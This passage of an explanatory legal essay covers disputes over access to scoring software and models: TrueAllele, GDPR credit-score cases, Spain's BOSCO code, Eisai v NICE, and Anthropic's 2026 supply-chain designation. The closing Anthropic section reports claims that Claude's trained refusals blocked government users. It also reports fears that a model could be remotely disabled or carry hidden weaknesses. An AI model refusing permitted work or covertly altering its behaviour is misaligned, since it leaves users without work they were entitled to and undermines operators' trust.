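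Under the ruling, a defendant must show a "particularized need" for the code to get it. Pickett did so with a detailed statement from Adams, whom his lawyers had also hired. The court found no error in TrueAllele and did not decide whether a jury could hear its results.

### The terms of inspection

By the time of the appeal, the two sides mostly disagreed about how the inspection would work. Cybergenetics had offered one before the trial judge ruled, on terms very different from those Pickett's lawyers proposed:

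| | Cybergenetics' first offer | Pickett's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | Handwritten only, and surrendered to the company | Notes, screenshots and short extracts of code for the expert's report |
| Use of the computer | Viewing the code under supervision and video recording | Viewing the code and using any necessary software |
| Who may inspect | An expert with no interest in competing software | An expert with no interest in competing software |
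| Penalty for a breach | Automatic $1 million fine | Civil and criminal sanctions for wilful violations |

The company later dropped its demand for the notes but kept the rule about handwriting and the automatic liability. Prosecutors also wanted the defence to carry $3 million of insurance. Fasciale left the final terms to the trial judge, with guidance that favoured Pickett. He had found no other case with such an automatic fine. A model order from the federal court in northern California, which handles some of the world's most valuable patent disputes, includes no financial penalty and lets experts print parts of the code. Fasciale thought contempt of court and professional discipline could deter leaks.

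### Reading the code or testing the program

Perlin said that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and would find the code valuable. A protective order addresses most of this concern, since it can bar anyone with an interest in a competitor from seeing the code, and companies routinely exchange code under such orders when they sue each other. The code could still leak, though, and a fine for contempt would not compensate Cybergenetics for the loss.

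He also argued that a full review was impractical. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code, and at ten lines an hour a person would need 17,000 hours, or about eight and a half years of full-time work. Fasciale used this figure against the company, because it made an inspection with pen and paper seem pointless. Adams wanted to run the code and see the records of past bugs, tests and changes, which would help him decide where to look. The 2007 order in the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Chun* had allowed 90 days for a report on the Alcotest's code, and the reviews and ten more days of testimony were over within six months. But the drivers had to pay for their own reviewers, which few people charged with drunk driving could afford alone.

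The vendors' best argument is that testing finds errors more reliably than reading code does. According to a court filing published by Cybergenetics, testing, not code review, had uncovered the problems in FST and STRmix. Fasciale conceded this about STRmix and accepted that the guidelines for forensic laboratories call for testing, not code review. With FST, however, the laboratory's own staff found the original problem, and nobody outside knew how they had fixed it until the defence read the code five years later. Researchers then needed tests to measure how much difference the fix made, but reading the code showed them what to test, which the published studies could not have done.

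Courts remain divided. In 2019, a New York appeals court held that the chance to cross-examine Perlin was enough to protect a defendant's right to confront the evidence. Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* reported that Cybergenetics had claimed trade secrets in more than ten earlier cases and won every time. In the prosecution of Clark Watson, a Virginia court ordered Cybergenetics to provide the code, and the company asked the court to reconsider and to amend the protective order.

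## Credit scores and public software in Europe: what counts as an explanation

The constitutional rule behind most of the American cases binds only governments. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also covers companies, and it gives people a right to information about automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, clarified much of what that right requires in two cases about credit scores. In 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over source code under a different law.

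### What Articles 15 and 22 provide

Article 15 lets a person ask an organisation whether it is processing data about her and, if so, see the data. When software makes a significant decision about her, she can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and be told the likely consequences. The first right would let Ruth Hale see the nurse's ratings, and the second would entitle her to an explanation of how they led to a cut in her care.

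Article 22 restricts the decisions themselves. It covers decisions that software makes on its own and that have legal effects on a person or affect her to a similar degree, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The article describes a right "not to be subject to" these decisions, but the CJEU treats it as a ban that applies even if nobody objects. An organisation can make such a decision only if:

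- it needs the decision to enter into or carry out a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards
- the person has explicitly consented

Even then, she must be able to have a human step in, give her side and contest the result. These rights belong only to people, so a company whose AI model got a bad score would have to rely on another law, such as the EU's AI Act.

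### SCHUFA: who made the decision?

A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after it received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA predicts whether people will repay a loan based on how others with similar characteristics have behaved. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, saying they were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

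If that was right, OQ could not get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had not made the decision, and the lender that had made it could not explain a calculation it had never seen. Houston's teachers had been in a similar position, since the school district made the decisions and SAS kept the method secret.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU closed this gap by treating the score itself as a decision. Article 22 applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's ability to pay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The effect was significant because, according to the referring German court, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

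The CJEU held that producing a credit score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The score therefore still falls under Article 22 when a bank employee signs every refusal, if the employee nearly always follows it. The CJEU relied on evidence of what lenders usually did, whereas the Wisconsin Supreme Court, facing a similar problem in *Loomis*, had accepted the judge's assurance that he had given the risk score little or no weight.

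The judges did not say how strong the reliance must be. If a bank rejects 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, its reliance is clearly strong enough. If it rejects 60 because its staff also look at payslips and savings, SCHUFA could argue that its score is only one piece of information. An applicant would struggle to rebut this because the bank holds the rejection figures.

The ruling also did not give OQ the weights or settle whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. SCHUFA needed one of the exceptions to the ban, and the only likely one was a German statute on credit scoring. The German court doubted that the statute qualified, partly because it regulated the use of scores rather than their production. The CJEU left that question to the German court. If the statute did not qualify, SCHUFA would be breaking the ban.

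### A phone contract for €10 a month

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its logic, and in 2019 a federal court found that it had broken the GDPR. The agency had told CK little more than that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

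CK won but still did not get an explanation. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, concluded that the agency had done enough, even though the agency had told her nothing new since the ruling. She went back to court. There were also signs that the agency's information was untrue, because it showed that her credit standing was very good, while the actual assessment had lost her a €10 contract.

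The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose. The expert's list was:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency gave CK for each factor
- the ranges within which different data got the same value, such as an age band

The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the agency had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. Someone could use the list to check whether the agency had used the formula it disclosed. If people with the same values as CK had received much better scores, the explanation would be false or incomplete.

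In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU did not adopt this list as a minimum. It started from the purpose of the information, which is to let a person give her view of an automated decision and contest it. She cannot do that without understanding the reasons, so Article 15 gives her a "genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and she must be able to tell which of her data it used. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and the company can't refuse to give one because its system is complicated.

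Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because either might be completely accurate and still leave her unable to say what went wrong. The judges suggested that a court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

### One explanation that fails and one that passes

Suppose a credit agency scores an invented customer, Lena Novak, with this formula:

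score = 500 − 20A − 80U + 10J

A is the number of times she has changed address in three years, U is the number of unpaid bills on her record, and J is the number of years in her current job. She has moved three times, has one unpaid bill and has been in her job for two years. Her score is 500 − 60 − 80 + 20 = 380, and the phone company requires 400. The agency might write to her:

> We calculated your score using a recognised statistical method that gives equal weight to several social and demographic factors. Your score was below the level our client requires. Our method is a trade secret, so we cannot give further details.

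This would fail. Novak cannot tell which data the agency used or what she might dispute. Sending her only the formula, with unexplained letters, would not help either. A formula this short would be clear enough if the agency labelled the letters and filled in her figures, but real scores can involve far more factors. A better letter would be:

> Your score was 380, and the phone company requires 400. Our records show three changes of address in the past three years and an unpaid €45 gym bill from March 2024, which both lowered your score. Your two years in your current job raised it slightly. You would have qualified without the gym bill, or with one fewer change of address. If any of this is wrong, you can write to us and a member of staff will review your score.

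This letter would probably pass. If Novak never joined that gym, she knows to dispute the bill. The letter also reveals little of the formula. A competitor could work out that one change of address and the bill are each worth at least 20 points, but not that the bill is worth 80.

### How a court weighs a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it did not have to tell CK anything more because of a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company cannot decide this for itself. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the customer's rights against the company's and decides how much the customer may see. The authority or court must consider trade secrets, but they cannot justify telling the customer nothing.

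Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The judges found this incompatible with the GDPR because a national law cannot determine the outcome before anyone has looked at the facts. The same procedure applies when the information includes other people's data, as the expert's list of comparison scores would.

This differs from the protective orders in the American cases, which let the scored person's own expert inspect the material. An Austrian customer may not need to pay for an expert, since the authority can examine the formula, but she then depends on the authority's skill and diligence. The Vienna court had also asked whether the authority should check that the company's explanation was true. The CJEU ruled on who must see the secret and how to weigh it, but did not expressly require anyone to recompute the score.

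### What the customer and the expert can each find

As with Hale's formula, a sincere explanation would not reveal a wrong weight. If a programmer had typed 20 instead of 2 for a change of address, the second letter would still accurately describe what the software did, even though Novak's score should have been 500 − 6 − 80 + 20 = 434, enough for the contract.

An expert with the code could find that mistake but would miss others. For example, the code wouldn't show that the gym bill belonged to a different Lena Novak.

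| Problem | A clear letter to Novak | Material for an expert |
|---|---|---|
| The unpaid bill is someone else's | She would spot it | The calculation would look correct |
| The code contains the wrong weight | She would not know | The code and the intended formula would reveal it |
| The agency explains a calculation it did not use | She might notice a contradiction, as in CK's case | Rerunning the real calculation would reveal it |
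| Most people with her score pay their bills | She would not know | Many people's scores and payment records would reveal it |

The last problem is validity, which even the source code would not settle. If the calculation is wrong, a customer who gets a strange explanation would at least have grounds to ask an authority to investigate.

### BOSCO and the electricity discount

Spain gives poorer households a discount on their electricity. Under the rules the Supreme Court described, the discount is 35% of the energy charge for "vulnerable" consumers and 50% for "severely vulnerable" ones. Eligibility depends mainly on income and household size, with special rules for some groups, such as large families and people on minimum pensions. An applicant's electricity company enters her details into a government program called BOSCO, which checks them and reports whether she qualifies. BOSCO gives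 a reason when it cannot complete the check, but not when it rejects her.

Civio, a non-profit foundation that monitors public institutions, asked for the program's specifications, test results and source code in September 2018. Spain's transparency council granted the first two in 2019 but refused the code on intellectual property grounds. Civio said it had found that BOSCO wrongly rejected widows and asked large families for a form of consent the law did not require. According to Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, the errors the foundation revealed in 2019 had kept eligible people from getting help. Civio wanted the code to check for others.

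Two lower courts ruled against Civio. Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) reversed their rulings in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) and ordered the government to provide the code. Civio's claim rested on Spain's freedom of information law, which anyone can use, so it did not need to show that BOSCO had refused it anything.

The government argued that nobody needed the code to challenge a refusal. The eligibility rules are public, so an applicant can prove that she meets them whether or not the software made a mistake. This argument is stronger here than for a credit score, which has no published rule to compare it with. But it is weak if she does not know which condition she failed according to BOSCO. Public rules also don't help people who assume the refusal is correct, and an automated error can affect everyone in the same situation.

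The government had already given Civio a description of how the program worked and a set of test cases. One of the lower courts thought these were enough to check the program. The Tribunal Supremo disagreed, because a description could not show precisely whether the program's instructions followed the law. For example, if the rules admitted anyone with an income of up to €12,000 but the code admitted only people with less than that, the description could state the rule correctly while the program rejected someone earning exactly €12,000. A test would catch this only if it used that exact figure.

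### The security objection

A ministry official said that releasing the code could help attackers find undiscovered flaws, get into connected databases and learn who was disabled or had been a victim of gender-based violence. Spain's national cryptology centre added that disclosing source code makes any application's vulnerabilities more severe.

The judges accepted that releasing the code carried a risk but did not think this alone justified a refusal. Every application carries some such risk, so the same reasoning would justify withholding all source code. The law instead required officials to weigh the interests in each case, and the lower courts had not done so. The code contained no applicants' data, and the government had described BOSCO as merely an auxiliary tool. The judges also pointed out that Spain had published the code of its COVID-19 contact-tracing app.

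They added that openness could improve security, because outsiders might find flaws and officials would have a reason to write safer software. They offered this only as a possibility, and no independent expert had examined BOSCO's code to establish whether openness would help security more than harm it. The stronger grounds for the decision are the importance of the discount and applicants' lack of any other good way to discover errors.

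The Tribunal Supremo agreed that the state owned the copyright in BOSCO. But copyright mainly lets creators recover their investment, and the state had written BOSCO to carry out a public duty, not to compete in a market. The judges suggested that conditions such as a confidentiality undertaking or a ban on sharing the code could deal with the remaining risk, much as protective orders did in the American criminal cases. A private vendor like Northpointe would have a stronger objection to disclosure, since its business depends on its software.

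The judges also separated this kind of access from the GDPR's right to an explanation. They wrote that the GDPR does not generally require an organisation to release its source code, but does not rule that out. In November 2024 Spain's data protection agency had classified BOSCO's results as automated decisions under Article 22, even though electricity companies pass them on. An applicant may therefore be able to use the GDPR to ask for the reasons in her own case, while Civio checks the program for everyone.

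Civio won the right to the code but still did not have it at the end of 2025, according to its *Management Report 2025*. The foundation has since been preparing to use the judgment against other public bodies. In August, Vink (2026) reported in *Hidden automated decisions for social services* that the foundation's priorities included algorithms used in social security and public employment services.

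## A drug company's right to run the model that judged its product: Eisai v NICE

The GDPR protects only people, so it gives a company no right to learn how someone scored its product. In 2008, the drug company Eisai won such a right in England under a different body of law. It wanted to test the spreadsheet that officials had used to decide that its Alzheimer's drug, donepezil, was too expensive for patients with mild disease. The case is the closest older parallel to an AI developer contesting an evaluation of its model.

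The officials worked for NICE, which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments are worth paying for. The NHS must normally fund a drug that NICE recommends but has no such duty for other drugs. In a later case, NICE's lawyer accepted that leaving a drug out "powerfully dissuades" doctors from prescribing it.

### What a cost per QALY means

A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) combines how long people live with how well they live. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year at half that quality counts as 0.5. To judge a drug, NICE compares patients who take it with similar patients who don't:

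cost per QALY = extra cost with the drug ÷ extra QALYs with the drug

At the time, NICE generally accepted a cost of up to about £20,000 per QALY and rarely accepted more than £30,000, according to the High Court's *Eisai Ltd. v The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (Nice)* (2007). Between those figures, it looked for special reasons to recommend a drug, such as the needs of a particular group of patients.

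Suppose a dementia drug costs £3,000 per patient and delays the move into full-time care by three months. Each month of delay saves the health service £300, so the net cost is £3,000 − £900 = £2,100. If quality of life is 0.6 at home and 0.36 in full-time care, each extra month at home adds (0.6 − 0.36) ÷ 12 = 0.02 QALYs, and three months add 0.06. The cost per QALY is £2,100 ÷ 0.06 = £35,000, and NICE would probably reject the drug.

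The manufacturer thinks the delay is four months, not three. That would reduce the net cost to £1,800 and raise the benefit to 0.08 QALYs, giving £22,500 per QALY, which NICE might accept. In a read-only spreadsheet, the manufacturer can see the three-month delay and the resulting £35,000 per QALY but cannot change either. In a fully executable one, it can replace the 3 with a 4 and see the new result. It can also try other values to find where the decision would change. Here the cost per QALY falls to £30,000 at a delay of three and a third months, about ten days longer than the model assumes.

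Anyone could work through this example on paper. The real model followed patients for five years and drew many of its values at random from a range, so one change could affect many cells. Rebuilding such a model from its published description is also difficult. *Replicating health economic models*, a small pilot study, found that most of the models it considered could not be fully replicated.

### How donepezil's cost fell from £94,000 to £31,000

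NICE's process was already unusually open. A team at Southampton University built the model under a government contract, and NICE invited companies, doctors and patient groups to comment at several stages. One round drew more than 8,000 contributions.

The first estimate for donepezil, in 2004, was about £94,000 per QALY. After complaints, NICE's committee asked for assumptions more favourable to the drugs, and the estimate fell to about £54,000. The committee then made further adjustments in the drug's favour and considered only patients with moderately severe disease, which lowered the estimate to between £31,000 and £38,000. The estimate therefore depended heavily on what NICE chose to put into the model, and only NICE and the Southampton team could try alternatives.

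Eisai asked for an executable copy of the spreadsheet on 28 February 2005, and NICE refused four days later. In November 2006 NICE restricted the drugs to moderately severe disease, although it had previously recommended them for mild disease too. Eisai sued, and in 2007 Mrs Justice Dobbs found that NICE had breached anti-discrimination law but rejected the complaint about the spreadsheet. Eisai appealed on that point.

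### Why NICE's objections failed

The Court of Appeal ruled for Eisai on 1 May 2008, in a judgment by Lord Justice Richards. He applied the common law, the rules that English judges have developed case by case. Under those rules, a public body that consults people must do so while it can still change its mind, give them enough reasons to respond intelligently, allow them enough time, and take their answers into account. Eisai therefore did not have to prove that it had a protected interest, as it would under the US Constitution's due process clauses. It might have struggled to do so, since nothing entitled it to have the NHS buy donepezil.

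NICE argued that the read-only copy disclosed enough because it showed the data and formulas. Richards replied that nobody could test the model's reliability thoroughly without running it. According to *Employment*, a Law Gazette round-up of recent rulings, he pointed out that NICE used the executable version for its own checks and required companies that submitted models to supply executable copies. NICE also said that checking the model was its job, not Eisai's. Richards accepted that NICE was responsible for the model's quality, but this did not settle whether the people it consulted should be able to test it themselves before commenting.

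Several facts weakened the confidentiality argument. The Southampton team regarded the model as its intellectual property, but the government had commissioned and paid for it, and the contract imposed no duty to keep it from the companies. NICE had offered everyone the read-only copy, which contained all the same information. There was no evidence that Southampton would have refused permission if NICE had pressed for it.

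NICE's last objection was that releasing the model would bring in more comments and delay each appraisal by two to three months, according to Casemine's summary of the judgment, *Eisai Ltd, R (on the application of) v. National Institute for Health*. Such a delay matters because patients may be waiting for a drug that NICE will eventually recommend. But this appraisal had already taken years, and NICE could set deadlines for comments. LAG's *R (Eisai Ltd) v NICE* quotes Richards as writing that courts should be "very slow" to let administrative considerations prevent disclosure that fairness otherwise required.

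The judges ordered NICE to give an executable copy of the model to everyone it had consulted, not just Eisai, and to allow 42 days for comments (PharmaTimes, *NICE Aricept court ruling*, 2008). They did not cancel the guidance, so the restriction stayed in force while NICE's critics tested the model.

### What the review found

NICE tried to appeal to the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, but did not get permission. It released the model in November 2008, and five organisations sent comments. NICE asked its Decision Support Unit, a group of academics, to assess them. In Longworth and Wailoo (2009), in *Donepezil, Rivastigmine, Galantamine and Memantine for the Treatment of Alzheimer's Disease*, the unit accepted four corrections. For moderate disease, the original model had given donepezil an extra cost of £1,931 and a benefit of 0.061 QALYs, equivalent to about 22 days in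 full health. The cost per QALY was £31,550, and the corrections changed it as follows:

| Mistake in the model | Cost per QALY after correction |
|---|---|
| It treated the rate at which patients entered full-time care as a probability | £31,556 |
| It treated known differences between patients, such as age, as uncertainty | £30,999 to £43,863, depending on age (with the rate also corrected) |
| It left out the first six months when discounting later costs and benefits | £31,053 |
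| It calculated a benefit for treated patients from the number of untreated patients who avoided full-time care | £30,287 |
| All four together | £28,561 to £41,041, depending on age |

The Alzheimer's Society, a charity, traced the last mistake to one cell. The read-only copy displayed the formulas, so a careful reader might have found the mistake there, but could not have used that copy to measure its effect.

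The corrections did not all help Eisai. Donepezil became better value for 74-year-olds with moderate disease, but worse for patients aged 64 and 70. For mild disease, the main point in dispute, the original figure was £63,749 and the corrected ones ranged from £51,660 to £77,464. All were far above £30,000, so these mistakes had not caused the restriction.

Longworth and Wailoo checked only calculation accuracy, meaning whether the model did what NICE's committee had been told it did. Eisai's larger complaints were about validity. It hired a team led by Jaime Caro, who had developed the model on which NICE's version was based. *Eisai Corporation of North America and Pfizer Inc. Decide not to Appeal*, a statement by the two companies, reported the team's view that NICE had wrongly given patients the same risk of death whatever their age or the severity of their disease, and had wrongly limited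 the drug's benefit to six months. Eisai had an obvious interest in these criticisms, but anyone with an executable model can test how much such an assumption matters. When Longworth and Wailoo halved the risk of death, the cost per QALY for mild disease fell to £54,026, still much too high for NICE.

*Mild Alzheimer's Patients Continue to be Denied Treatment*, by Eisai and its partner Pfizer, refers to "four significant errors". Pharmafile's *NICE defies pressure and keeps restrictions on Alzheimer's* quotes NICE's chief executive, Andrew Dillon, describing "minor changes to the model". The figures support Dillon's description for mild disease, but the corrections mattered more for moderate disease, where the original estimate was already close to the limit. NICE left its guidance unchanged in June 2009. Eisai and Pfizer did not appeal, because Dillon had promised an early review if nobody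 appealed.

### How the guidance eventually changed

For that review, another academic group, PenTAG, built a new model, and the companies found a contradiction in it. One equation implied that a one-point difference on a test of mental ability was associated with a difference of almost three months in the time until a patient entered institutional care, while another implied a difference of about ten days. PenTAG admitted in *AChEIs and memantine for Alzheimer's Disease* (2010) that it had "incorrectly modelled the treatment effect". Correcting the error made all the drugs substantially better value.

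In January 2011, NICE's *Final Appraisal Determination* recommended donepezil and two similar drugs for mild as well as moderate Alzheimer's disease. Eisai got this result almost six years after asking for the executable spreadsheet, but the court case did not directly cause it. Scrip's *NICE U-turn on Alzheimer's guidance* attributed the change mainly to new evidence and the new model. The companies' criticism of PenTAG also relied on comparing two equations, which they could do without an executable copy.

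The ruling led NICE to accept that it must release executable models on request, according to Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case*.

### When someone else owns the data

NICE had a better reason for secrecy in the High Court's *Servier Laboratories Ltd v National Institute for Health & Clinical Excellence* (2009). Servier made strontium ranelate, an osteoporosis drug that NICE recommended only for a limited group of women. The model behind that decision used unpublished equations that predicted a woman's fracture risk from factors such as her age, bone density and smoking. Professor John Kanis owned the equations and had supplied them on condition that the modellers keep them confidential. Even a read-only copy of the model would have let someone work out the equations from the results, so NICE released nothing, and its own appraisal committee had not seen the model either.

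Mr Justice Holman held that *Eisai* did not require NICE to disclose every model. Breaking a promise of confidentiality would be unethical, and researchers would stop sharing their data. But NICE should make such promises only in exceptional cases, when the material is important enough and NICE has tried hard enough to get permission to disclose it. Even after making a justified promise, NICE must take "all reasonable steps" to get permission later.

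NICE had not done so. In February 2008 Kanis offered in principle to make his algorithms available and proposed a meeting with Dillon. One internal email suggested simply repeating the request, so that NICE would formally have done its duty. Dillon had a colleague telephone Kanis, then sent a letter that never arrived, and waited more than seven weeks before following it up. The two men never met. Holman thought NICE should have arranged a meeting and proposed terms for named people at each organisation to see the data in confidence, much like an American protective order. Kanis, who was by then giving evidence for Servier, said he would not object to limited disclosure of that kind.

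If Kanis had flatly refused to let the model be released, NICE could have kept it secret, and Servier would have had to accept a decision based on figures it could not check. The federal court in Idaho was stricter about the assessment manual that its publisher refused to release.

### Challenging the result itself

Access to a model does not let a company ask a judge to redo the evaluation. Eisai and Servier used judicial review, in which courts examine whether a public body acted lawfully and fairly, not whether it made the best decision. *Health technology appraisal and the courts* (Syrett, 2010) describes two similar disputes in Australia. Pfizer won a ruling that the country's drug appraisal committee had acted unfairly by relying on evidence that patients were using a rival treatment more than expected, without giving Pfizer a chance to explain why its drug Viagra might be different.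 GlaxoSmithKline lost its claim about an anti-smoking drug. It had not seen the details of reports that patients were wasting tablets, but it knew the committee was concerned about waste and could respond to that.

Servier also disputed how NICE had read its clinical evidence. In a trial of 4,932 people, its drug appeared to reduce hip fractures by 15%, a result that could easily have been due to chance. A later analysis of older women at high risk found a 36% reduction. The European drug regulator had requested and accepted that analysis, but NICE used the 15% figure because researchers had chosen the subgroup after the trial. Holman thought NICE was entitled to do this and had explained itself well enough. The Court of Appeal disagreed about the explanation, holding that NICE needed to give adequate reasons for departing from the view of a body of similar standing and had not done so, according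 to Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal allows challenge to NICE decision* (2010). A company can therefore use one expert agency's favourable evaluation to demand a fuller explanation from another.

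## Anthropic's supply-chain designation and the process owed to a developer

Eisai had several chances to comment before NICE restricted its drug. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, had no chance to comment before the US Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War) labelled it a national security risk in March 2026. The department used two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. A judge in California ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process, but an appeals court in Washington, reviewing the designation under the other statute, ruled that it had not.

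Officials based the designation on their judgment of Anthropic as a supplier, not on a test of Claude, so there was no score to replicate or threshold to dispute. Anthropic saw the analysis behind that judgment only after it had sued.

### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. Anthropic's terms for the department had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and attack a target without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. According to the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026),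 Anthropic's training and testing had convinced it that Claude could not yet do either job safely. The department held that a private company should not dictate how the military makes operational decisions.

On February 24, Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at a meeting with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, the department would either label it a supply chain risk, treating it as a threat to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

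Amodei refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The government's lawyer later conceded in court that the contractor ban had "absolutely no legal effect at all". Anthropic received the formal letters, dated March 3, on March 4.

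### The two statutes

Both laws let officials keep risky technology out of government systems, but they differ in ways that affected the outcome:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| What officials must find | The exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
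| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it | Before the decision, or as soon as practicable afterwards if national security is urgent |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, which alone can review these decisions |

Congress passed § 3252 because it feared that a global technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The department had never before applied the supply-chain designation to an American company.

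### A four-page memo

The only analysis behind the § 3252 designation was a memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary who had also been a principal negotiator in the contract talks. Michael wrote that Anthropic's risk had grown during the talks because the company insisted on terms stricter than the law and wanted what he called an approval role in operations. He later said the department would have had to call Anthropic in real time for an exception to its terms. He also cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and an executive's questions about the use of Claude in an active operation. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat.

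Most of this concerns the company's intentions, which nobody can check by redoing a calculation. But whether Anthropic could disable a model on the department's systems is a question of fact. Anthropic's answer was that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the department installs it. To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. The government offered no evidence to the contrary. The mistake resembles the typing error in Ruth Hale's assessment, because Anthropic could have pointed it out at once if anyone had shown the company the memo.

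### What Judge Lin found missing

Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August, in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She first had to identify a protected interest. Under a doctrine called stigma-plus, damage to reputation can qualify if the government also takes away a legal right. Lin found that the government had branded Anthropic an adversary and removed its right to be considered for federal work. She did not need to decide whether Anthropic's existing contracts were property.

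The government argued that Anthropic had suffered no real stigma, since its revenue had grown between April and June. Judge Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already in force by then.

She then applied the *Mathews* test. The memo's mistake showed how likely an error was when the company had no chance to reply. She accepted that national security can be a very strong interest but found no sign of urgency. The department had used Claude under the same restrictions for over a year and planned to take six months to remove it. Urgency would exist if, for example, a suspected terrorist group could move its money before the government froze it.

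The government said that Anthropic could ask it to reconsider or go to court after the designation, and that § 3252 lets officials limit what they disclose. Lin replied that secrecy could not explain the lack of notice, because the government had filed the entire record on the public docket.

By the summer the government had stopped defending the claim about remote control. It argued instead that AI models are opaque, so a future version of Claude might contain a hidden weakness. That is a reasonable concern about any developer's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other "black box" AI. The department also decides when to install a new version, so it would have time to hear from Anthropic first.

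Lin also held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and had broken § 3252. She repeated that the department was free to choose another supplier.

### What a company may see when officials cite national security

The leading case on disclosure is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (D.C. Circuit, 2014). Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, had bought four companies that planned wind farms in Oregon, near airspace used by the US Navy. President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them after a review by CFIUS, the committee of officials that examines foreign investments. Ralls complained that it had no chance to see and rebut the evidence. The appeals court held that due process entitled Ralls to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, but not to see anything classified.

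Judge Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, applied the same principle to a maker of laser sensors for cars. The department had put Hesai on a public list of "Chinese military companies", which made it ineligible for some federal contracts and grants. Garcia, writing for the D.C. Circuit, required this sequence:

1. Officials reach a tentative decision.
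2. They notify the company and give it the unclassified material they intend to rely on.
3. The company replies, at least in writing.
4. Officials make the final decision, which may be the same.

Hesai did not have to identify a contract it had lost or show that its reply would have changed anyone's mind. The department argued that advance notice would let companies hide their links to foreign governments. Garcia accepted that a specific danger like this could justify delaying notice, but the department had not explained how the danger applied to a publicly traded company that was already on the list.

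A company shown only unclassified material can have very little to respond to. Suppose an official's file on an AI developer contains a memo about its contract terms and a classified report about one of its engineers. The developer can answer the memo, but if the decision was based on the report, its reply won't address the reason for the decision. The same would be true if the decision was based on a classified test result. In Anthropic's case, the rule would have been valuable because the mistaken memo turned out not to need secrecy.

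### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation

In April the appeals court hearing Anthropic's challenge under § 4713 refused to suspend the designation. It contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing how the military obtains AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 the court ruled against the company, two to one.

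Writing for the D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas rejected the due process claim because the department had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had then given it a fair opportunity to object. Anthropic (2026) said in its brief that it received the formal determination on March 19, 16 days after Hegseth signed it. By early June, the company had received the department's decision on whether to reconsider.

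Lin had required that Anthropic get a chance to respond before the designation, while Katsas accepted a chance to respond afterwards. His view fits § 4713, which allows the designation to come first when national security is urgent. It fits less easily with *Hesai*, which a different panel of the same court had decided five weeks earlier. One could reconcile his view with *Hesai* by arguing that doubts about software in use during a military operation are more pressing than doubts about a company's place on a list. But the department had also told Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which makes the urgency less clear.

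Katsas found ample support for the department's view of the risk, for reasons that did not depend on remote control. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and these restrictions had stopped government users more than once. The dispute over the overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. A commander has good reason to worry about that, even if the supplier is honest and well-meaning.

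Lin had found similar evidence less persuasive. One set of refusals came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using. Anthropic had worked to fix that problem. Amodei had also confirmed before the designation that the company did not object to the operation.

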